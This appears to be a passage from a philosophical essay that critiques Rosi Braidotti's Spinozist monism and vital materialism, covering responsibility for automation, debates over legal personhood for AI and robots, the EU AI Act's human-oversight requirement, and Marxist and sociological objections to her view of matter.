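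Braidotti's account of responsibility starts from location. People are accountable for the particular place they occupy, including its history and its share of power, and they cannot speak for humanity in general. In the Tanner Lectures, she says that accountability is both epistemic and ethical, because it concerns how people produce knowledge and how they treat others. Europeans, for example, should answer for the history of colonialism and its effects on migrants today. On this view, a relational self is still responsible, because it must answer for its relations.

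Braidotti combines her Spinozist monism with affirmative ethics, which aims to increase what people and other beings can do together. She argues that a community should not depend on guilt, mourning or a shared fear of catastrophe. In *Anthropos Redux*, she looks instead for projects that are collective and non-profit, accept mutual dependence, link theory to practice and try out unrealised possibilities. She describes these criteria as frames for a continuing experiment, "not moral injunctions". The experiment is limited by how much bodies can take, and she calls these limits thresholds of sustainability.

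This ethics is attractive for people who are starting something, but it offers less to people who have already been harmed. A person who has lost a job or a relative may want an apology, compensation or a conviction, all of which address a past wrong. Braidotti does consider the past, as her remarks on Europe show, and she says that affirmation should honour pain. But a court also needs rules for deciding which member of an assemblage is liable.

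In *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation for the legal claim of LLM personhood*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan objects to Braidotti's apparent assumption, in *Posthuman Knowledge*, that giving legal subjectivity to non-humans is progressive in itself. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.) He sees the appeal when the non-human is part of nature, but a firm might use the legal status of its robots to protect itself from challenges over mass redundancies. Giving some legal autonomy to "data doubles", the profiles that people's online activity generates, might also weaken those people's claims to the data. He points out that corporations have had a form of legal personhood for a couple of hundred years, with results that fit poorly with Braidotti's politics.

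Suppose that a car maker installs welding robots and dismisses its welders, who sue. The firm replies that the robots displaced them. If agency requires intention and reason, this defence fails because the robots had no intentions. The directors wanted lower costs, believed that robots would reduce them, and gave the order. The case is harder if a planning program recommended the purchase and a dozen managers each approved one step, because it is then hard to find anyone who intended the whole outcome.

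On the relational account, the robots count as acting because they increase what the firm can do and reduce what the welders can do. The bank that lent the money and the rival that automated first also act. This account describes more realistically how redundancies happen, but the firm's lawyers could use it in the firm's defence, because every further cause seems to reduce the firm's share of responsibility.

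Degrees of agency can also count against the firm, which could have retrained the welders, delayed the purchase or kept both the welders and the robot. The robot could do none of these things. Spinoza's stricter test also supports holding the firm responsible, since the robot's movements follow largely from a program that people wrote. The relational account can therefore reach this verdict, provided we add a rule that those with the most power to change an arrangement are responsible for it. Braidotti's attention to inequalities of power suggests such a rule, but it does not follow from her monism.

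Making the robot a legal person would fit Braidotti's theory badly, because it would single out one machine as the holder of rights and debts, while she argues that nothing in the arrangement acts alone. Carrigan's objection therefore counts more against her hopes for legal reform than against her account of agency.

Carrigan has a similar worry about language models. He draws on Sasha Fegan, who describes AI companies taking an interest in the welfare of their models, and the chatbot company Character.AI arguing in an American federal court that free-speech law protects its chatbots' output. Fegan finds it chilling that the two developments might converge, and Carrigan wants a philosophical basis for rejecting that convergence. He says posthumanists have helped to create a climate in which such claims seem viable, but he does not blame Braidotti for either development. Posthumanists' influence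 on that climate is hard to prove or disprove. A company could also win protection for a chatbot's output without anyone regarding the chatbot as a person, because the company and its users have their own speech rights.

Carrigan does not think the older humanism is a safe alternative either. Following the sociologist Pierpaolo Donati, he argues that people who define the human by individual capacities will have to keep revising their definition as machines reproduce those capacities. The narrower account of agency has the same problem, because a system that plans and gives reasons may start to meet that account's conditions, and the robots in the car factory might one day run on such a system. Carrigan is drawn instead to Donati's "relational humanism", in which a person comes to be through relations with others.

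He is thus closer to Braidotti than his criticism suggests. In *Ontological and cultural humanism* (2023), he separates the claim that humans have unique powers from the belief that the social category of the human is inviolable. He has little attachment to the second, but complains that critics of it often reject the first without enough argument. Braidotti's case against "Man" as a political standard shows how easily this happens, since the standard could be unjust even if humans do have unique powers.

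### Artificial intelligence and the law

In *Posthuman Ethics for AI*, Braidotti (2025) writes mostly about who owns AI. She begins with the alliance between Donald Trump and the heads of American technology companies, especially Elon Musk. She says their centralised and unchecked business model poses "serious existential threats to our collective futures". She accuses transhumanists, who want to use technology to enhance or replace humans, of neglecting the present state of the planet and the social effects of their plans.

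Braidotti's main complaint is that companies promote AI in the name of a single "humanity" whose interests match their own. AI is "computational statistics to the nth power", and it tends to treat people who differ from the dominant data as errors. She cites face recognition, automated border control and military drones. She wants participation, consultation and regulation, for instance along the lines the European Commission has proposed, as well as open, decentralised systems that communities run themselves.

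The essay never mentions Spinoza or monism, and most of it does not depend on them. A liberal who believes in individual rights could object to biased data and concentrated corporate power for much the same reasons. The relational theory appears when Braidotti says that we are "never 'just human'", because all living beings are mixed up with bacteria, animals, plants and now algorithms. This explains why she will not simply defend humanity against machines, but it gives no guidance on which algorithms to regulate or who should own them.

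She also hopes to reimagine AI as "an agent of radical relationality", which marginalised groups could reclaim as "a tool for their own empowerment". The second phrase is more conventional, since a tool serves someone's purposes. If AI is an agent in any stronger sense, its effects may not be the ones those groups want. In practice, her essay treats AI as something for people to regulate and redesign. She does not call for it to have legal personhood, and she and Carrigan would largely agree on this subject.

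The legal scholar Krištofík (2026) has since used Braidotti's work against the European approach that she recommends. His *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the EU's AI Act and the expert guidelines behind it, which call for "human-centric" AI and give human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status". He thinks this approach sets humans against machines and implicitly treats the human as a self-sufficient individual who owns property and works for a living. He combines Braidotti's ideas with those of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who gives inherent value to everything that exists as information. Floridi sat on the expert group and called its human-centric approach both "anachronistic" and "trivially true".

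Krištofík uses Spinoza to show that Braidotti and Floridi are compatible, since both see reality as one field of relations with no hierarchy given in advance. But Spinoza's own views on minds and animals show that a single substance does not rule out hierarchy.

Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Krištofík considers this nearly unattainable with opaque machine learning, and proposes to read it as a demand for "relational accountability". Under this reading, developers would have to be transparent, monitoring would continue after a system came into use, and many people would each understand part of how it worked. He cites a study of courts by Francesco Gualdi and Antonio Cordella, which found that accountability improved when courts made AI a full part of their workflow. He sets aside the question of legal personhood for AI.

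These measures are sensible, and one could adopt them all without any view about substance. By Krištofík's own account, the Act's preamble already calls for traceability, explainability and monitoring. He adds a willingness to give up the assumption that humans must always be in control, and he expects looser oversight to encourage innovation. The companies that worry Braidotti would probably welcome looser oversight. Spreading oversight across a network can also leave a gap when something goes wrong. If a hospital's system sets a pump to deliver the wrong dose, good records will help investigators find out why, but a nurse still has to be able to switch the pump off.

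## Is this a vitalist metaphysics, and does that count against it?

In *Anthropos Redux*, Braidotti credits the French Spinozists with "the staggering combination of 'vitalist materialism'" and adopts the label for her own position. The combination is surprising because materialists and vitalists were opponents for most of the nineteenth century. Whether her vitalism counts against her depends on what she means by the word, which people use for a theory of what animates living things, a theory of matter, and an attitude towards life.

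### What vitalism can mean

In biology, vitalism is the belief that matter needs an added life force to be alive. In the early 1890s the German embryologist Hans Driesch shook apart the two cells of a newly divided sea urchin egg, and each cell grew into a small but complete larva. He reasoned that no machine could do that after being cut in half, so something non-physical, which he called entelechy, had to be steering the embryo. Biologists dropped the idea because it predicted nothing, and they later explained such results by the signals that pass between cells. This kind of vitalism is dualist because it treats ordinary matter as dead until something else brings it to life.

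Vital materialists deny that matter needs any such help, because they think it is already active. The political theorist Jane Bennett, whose *Vibrant Matter* (2010) is the best-known statement of this view, contrasts it with "soul vitalism", which separates life from matter. According to Paul Rekret's *A critique of new materialism* (2016), she finds soul vitalism in George W. Bush's opposition to research on human embryos.

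Vitalism can also be an ethical stance that values life in all its forms and tries to increase what living things can do. People can hold this stance with or without a vitalist theory of matter. Jains, for example, believe that souls and matter are entirely different, yet they go further than almost anyone else to avoid harming living things. A biotechnology company, on the other hand, may be sure that cells organise themselves but see this only as a way to make money.

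Braidotti accepts vital materialism and the ethical stance, but not the added life force. In *The Residual Spirituality in Critical Theory*, the postface to a volume on religion in public life, she calls classical vitalism "a flawed holistic notion" and links it to the organic philosophies of European fascism. She says contemporary vitalism is about "relations, flows, and assemblages". Her objections are mostly to the politics of the older vitalists. Her monism gives her a better objection, because if there is only matter, nothing outside it could bring it to life.

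Even so, she often writes as if a life force existed. In the same postface she describes desire as a drive "by intelligent matter to express itself", and writes of Life's "relentless and monstrous energy". Her monism commits her to treating this energy as just a name for what cells, animals and ecosystems do. Biologists need not object to that use, but the energy then explains nothing. If it were meant to explain something that chemistry leaves out, it would play the same role as Driesch's entelechy and would need evidence that he never found.

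### Spirituality without God

Hegelian Marxists dismissed Spinoza's monism as inherently mystical. Braidotti keeps some spirituality in her own version. She argues that political action and spiritual values are compatible, and that anyone who believes in justice, freedom and equality is "a believer, albeit of the non-theistic kind". The spirituality she keeps is a sense of intimacy with the world and hope for a better future, though nothing guarantees it. She describes the resulting ethics as "resolutely atheistic", with no God, no final redemption and no life after death for the individual.

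An atheist could accept all of this, but the argument conflates two kinds of belief. Believing in equality means being committed to it, whereas believing that matter is intelligent means thinking that this is true. Braidotti writes that all beliefs are acts of faith. That may be a fair description of political commitments, but if it also applies to her theory of matter, the theory has no better support than the religious doctrines she rejects.

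Braidotti's view of death is harder to accept. She says that what humans truly desire is to disappear and let life flow on without them, and she calls this drive conatus, which in Spinoza is a striving to persevere. Because zoe continues after the individual dies, she thinks a person can make friends with death as something impersonal. Tiziana Terranova's review of *The Posthuman*, *The (European) Posthuman Predicament* (2014), finds the book at its "most visionary and lyrical" on this subject, but Terranova also thinks that so much cosmic energy threatens to overwhelm single subjects. Braidotti insists that she does not deny the reality of loss. Still, the survival of life in general does not restore the particular person whom mourners have lost.

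### Has she earned her claims about matter?

Since Kant, philosophers who make claims about matter itself have had to explain how human minds, with their particular senses and concepts, could know such things. Rekret argues that Bennett, Braidotti and the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad replace this question with an ethical one, about whether people are open to matter or resent it. He calls this "epistemic blackmail", because anyone who still asks how the three theorists know this looks arrogant or resentful, and the theorists can set the doubt aside without answering it.

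In Braidotti's case, he says, the argument relies on history. She holds that automation, biotechnology and the ecological crisis have already ended the human being as a separate, self-governing mind. If such a mind no longer exists, nobody has to take its objections very seriously. The theorist's job is then to find the right response to this situation. Braidotti contrasts her own "affirmative" response with the "reactive" one of people who feel mainly fear and vulnerability.

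Braidotti's own writing partly supports him. In the postface, she calls the philosopher Simon Critchley's view of politics "unethical" and accuses him of hiding pessimism behind "a thin veneer of tragic affectivity". She also opposes "the cynicism of neo-Marxists and the nostalgia of neo-Hegelians". These are complaints about her opponents' moods, but she and Critchley disagree about ethics, where it is reasonable to ask how an attitude affects the people who hold it. The contrast between affirmative and reactive responses is also ethical. So "blackmail" seems too strong. A fairer criticism would be that Braidotti hardly discusses how anyone could know that matter is intelligent.

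The best Spinozist reply open to Braidotti is that human beings are part of nature, so there is no gap between mind and matter for knowledge to cross. Anyone who asks how knowledge crosses it is assuming the dualism she rejects. But this uses monism to answer a doubt about monism. It also fails to show that we know what nature is like, because people can be part of nature and wrong about it, as the astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe were.

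Braidotti could add that scientists study matter without first settling on a theory of knowledge. A biologist can find out how a membrane forms without refuting Kant. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theory of knowledge must come first, but biologists have experiments that could prove them wrong, and she would need something comparable for the claim that all matter is intelligent.

Braidotti does appeal to science, which worries Terranova, who calls the move from Spinoza's substance to molecular biology one of the "most audacious and deceptively easy leaps" in *The Posthuman*. Terranova asks whether it risks turning Spinoza's ontology into "a truth confirmed by science", which would leave philosophy subordinate to the natural sciences. This should trouble Braidotti, because the book is partly a defence of the humanities against pressure to imitate those sciences. Later research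 could also overturn today's biology, so a philosopher who relies on it has to be willing to give up her view of matter if that happens.

### The Human Genome Project

Rekret's political objection starts from a different history of dualism. He traces the modern division between mind and matter to the beginnings of capitalism, when landowners enclosed common land and people who lost it had to work for wages. Descartes's picture of the body as a mechanism suited employers who wanted predictable workers. John Locke then argued that people come to own natural things by mixing their labour with them, which made unworked nature look like waste that was free to be claimed. If Rekret is right, dualism is built into property and work, and philosophers cannot end it by persuading people to feel more connected to matter.

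He gives the example of John Moore, a leukaemia patient who had his spleen removed. University researchers turned cells from it into a valuable cell line and patented it. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California decided that Moore had no property rights in the cell line because it was the researchers' invention, but allowed him to sue over their failure to tell him about their plans. Although the laboratory had blurred the line between a person and a product, the law still sharply distinguished the scientists, whose mental work created property, from the patient, who had supplied the raw material.

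Rekret acknowledges that Braidotti, unlike Bennett, takes the selling of life seriously. But he objects that she sees capital as taking over existing processes rather than transforming them. He says she therefore stops criticising capital once it has taken the form of technology.

His main evidence is Braidotti's discussion, in several books, of the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to sequence human DNA. She praises the project for racing to put the genome in the public domain before the entrepreneur Craig Venter could patent it. But she distrusts people who celebrate it as the start of a new united humanity, because only a shared fear of privatisation unites them, and she considers fear a poor basis for a community. In *Transpositions* she still hopes the project could encourage a "global sense of interconnectedness" between humans and their environment, and so become a source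 of resistance.

Rekret argues that this choice between a patented genome and a shared one leaves out the most important fact, which is that governments paid for the project to save British and American drug companies the cost of licensing other firms' gene patents. The companies could then use the free sequence to develop and patent their own products, so the apparent commons was a public subsidy to private industry.

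Rekret exaggerates the motive behind the Human Genome Project. It began in 1990, eight years before Venter founded the company that raced against it, and the scientists who planned it had medical and biological reasons. Rekret's claim about who benefits is stronger. Anyone may read the sequence, but turning it into a patented drug takes laboratories, capital and lawyers. Braidotti's question about whether people support the project out of hope or fear does not address who benefits.

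She can reply that a technology may trap people and also increase what they can do, so critics should attack how companies own it without rejecting the technology itself. Her later essay on AI, which is mostly about ownership, shows that she is willing to make that criticism. This answers the accusation that she exempts capital altogether, but it does not fully answer Rekret, because ownership also influences which technologies exist. A company that makes its money from patents will probably develop a new drug before it looks for a new use for an old one.

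He has a similar complaint about Bennett, who treats the American dispute over embryo research as a clash between two kinds of vitalism. Bush restricted federal funding but kept it for sixty existing lines of embryonic stem cells, which gave the few companies holding the patents a captive market. A theory of what Bush believed about life would not have predicted this exception, which lobbying by biotechnology companies explains much better.

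### Does vitalism paralyse human agency?

Marxists have often worried that people who see themselves as products of larger forces will stop trying to change anything. In *Like a Face Drawn in the Sand at the Edge of the Sea*, Jan Rehmann (2026) applies this worry to sixty years of theory, arguing that one antihumanist line connects French structuralism with today's new materialism. The title comes from Michel Foucault's prediction that "man" would be erased. On Rehmann's account, Althusser reduced people to effects of social structures, the early Judith Butler reduced them to effects of language, and Barad has now extended the approach to matter. He says that in each case the people who act disappear from view, which absolves them of responsibility and paralyses them when both ecological collapse and a high-tech form of fascism threaten them.

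Rehmann's main cases are Foucault and Deleuze, not Braidotti, so his argument applies to her only as far as she shares their assumptions. She takes a great deal from Deleuze, but she rejects theories that explain the subject through language, and she insists that someone must be accountable. She also says that humans bear a special responsibility for the ecological crisis, which is close to what Rehmann wants.

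Her remarks about disappearing are harder to defend against him. A person whose deepest wish is to merge with the environment seems unlikely to organise a strike. In the postface, Braidotti addresses part of this problem by distinguishing two French terms. *La politique* is ordinary politics, in which people use institutions and protest to oppose injustice. *Le politique* is the slower process by which they change their habits, desires and relations with others. She calls ordinary opposition a necessary form of resistance.

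But she is mostly interested in the slower process, and says its aim is not to storm "the Bastille of capitalism". Whether this amounts to paralysis depends on what people do next. Feminist groups in the 1970s began by changing how women understood their own lives, and many of their members went on to campaign for new laws. A group that only worked on its members' desires would better support Rehmann's criticism.

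The philosopher Peter Hallward had already made a related criticism of Deleuze, and Braidotti cites him for the charge that monism and Spinozist ethics are aristocratic, remote from real life and potentially authoritarian. She replies that vital materialism is "ontologically pacifist", and that people can recognise how everything is connected and still notice destructive relationships. The second part of the reply is true, but the first is doubtful. A tick is closely connected to the mammal it feeds on, and an occupying army to the town it occupies. If peace is better than war, the reason cannot be that everything is related.

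### Can everything be a subject?

In *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, the sociologist Simon Susen (2022) treats what he calls Braidotti's "monistic vitalism" more sympathetically than Rekret does. He thinks she offers a powerful framework for understanding exclusion and for extending empathy to other species. He mainly objects that her concepts cover too much. If animals, seeds, minerals and machines can all belong to the "subject", he argues, the word refers to "everything and nothing".

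Susen has the same trouble with Braidotti's "we". She writes that "we" are becoming posthuman, but he cannot tell whether this includes all living beings or only some. He also doubts that all humans are becoming posthuman, since access to technology and other resources varies with class, gender, ethnicity and age. Life in this century has changed a woman who sews clothes in a factory very differently from an executive with a team of AI agents.

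Susen's most serious worry is what he calls "vitalist relativism". He thinks that by not saying what makes humans distinctive, Braidotti risks giving every being the same moral agency and human rights the same status as the rights of anything else. He lists language, self-awareness, morality and reason among the distinctive features, and argues that no account of moral agency can do without them. He wants to keep these distinctions without using them to justify human domination of nature.

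Braidotti has a good answer to the charge about moral agency, which is that giving value to every living thing does not mean giving every living thing the same abilities. Newborn babies have rights even though they cannot yet make moral choices. Susen himself quotes a passage that calls for "recognizing the respective degrees of intelligence, ability, and creativity of all organisms". But, as with the oncomouse, her egalitarianism does not settle which of these differences matter.

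He also points out that Braidotti rejects the idea of a fixed human nature, yet makes a universal claim about human beings when she describes subjects everywhere as changeable, many-sided and relational. This is less damaging than it sounds, because she could accept a modest account of human nature without going back to the ideal of "Man" that she attacks. Such an account would also help her answer his complaint about the missing human features.

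### Judging monism by what people can do with it

Much of Braidotti's defence of monism is practical. In *Anthropos Redux*, she writes that the "essential advantage of monism consists in its political implications", and recommends it as the "most productive and pragmatic framework" for rethinking the subject. It helps people see connections between issues such as the greenhouse effect, racism and consumerism. It also supports her idea of difference without a dominant standard.

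She adds a warning that partly answers Susen. Humans may all be in the ecological crisis together, but this must not "flatten out the power differentials" among them. Braidotti likewise opens *The Posthuman* by observing that some people do not count as fully human even now. An essay on the website Critical Posthumanism shows why the warning matters. It objects to descriptions of the plantation that place Black and brown people among its exploited "lifeforms", because these leave white planters their humanity and agency while the people they exploited lose theirs a second time. The essay then quotes Braidotti's remark that the category of the human "indexes access to privileges and entitlements", as a sign that posthumanists are learning from scholars of race. Braidotti clearly sees the danger, but her attention to history is what protects her from it, because we cannot tell who owned whom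 from the fact that planters and slaves consist of the same matter.

Some of monism's practical benefits may be real. Krištofík argues that regulators would protect human values more fully, and could also protect the environment, if they stopped dividing the world into humans and machines. But people can reach similar results from other starting points. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person and recognised it as an indivisible and living whole. The law draws on the beliefs of Māori who live along the river, not on Spinoza, and members of parliament could vote for it without sharing those beliefs. A relational view of nature helped bring the law about, but that does not show which relational view is true, or whether any of them is.

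Monism has also had much worse political results. The German zoologist Ernst Haeckel (1834–1919) believed in a single substance that was both matter and spirit, and he named Spinoza as his forerunner. He also ranked the human races and argued for killing severely disabled newborns. Yet the German Monist League, which he founded in 1906, attracted pacifists and feminists. Braidotti can fairly say that she doesn't share Haeckel's politics. But if people with such different politics can share a belief in one living matter, that belief cannot be what makes her politics good.

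In *Pragmatism* (1907), William James asked what practical difference it would make if the world were one. He found that it is one in some respects, since gravity links all bodies, but not in others, and he sided with the pluralists. So even a reader who judges philosophical theories by their consequences may not accept monism.

The more basic difficulty is that a belief can be useful and false. A patient may recover faster because she overestimates her chances, but her optimism is not evidence about her illness. Practical reasons carry more weight where evidence cannot settle a question, and perhaps it cannot settle whether reality is ultimately one. That would permit people to adopt monism as a working assumption, but not to say that molecular biology supports it or that dualists are wrong about matter.

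Braidotti could accept this and treat monism as a tool. She already describes the posthuman as a "figuration", an image that helps people to imagine what they are becoming. Herbrechter (2026) writes in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* that she and other feminist new materialists use such figures for their "perceived 'subversive' political potential", an approach he has criticised elsewhere. It is reasonable to judge a figure by its usefulness. Treating monism as a figure would also answer Rekret's objection, since choosing a different tool is not a moral failing. But Braidotti seems to mean it literally when she writes that matter is one, intelligent and self-organising.
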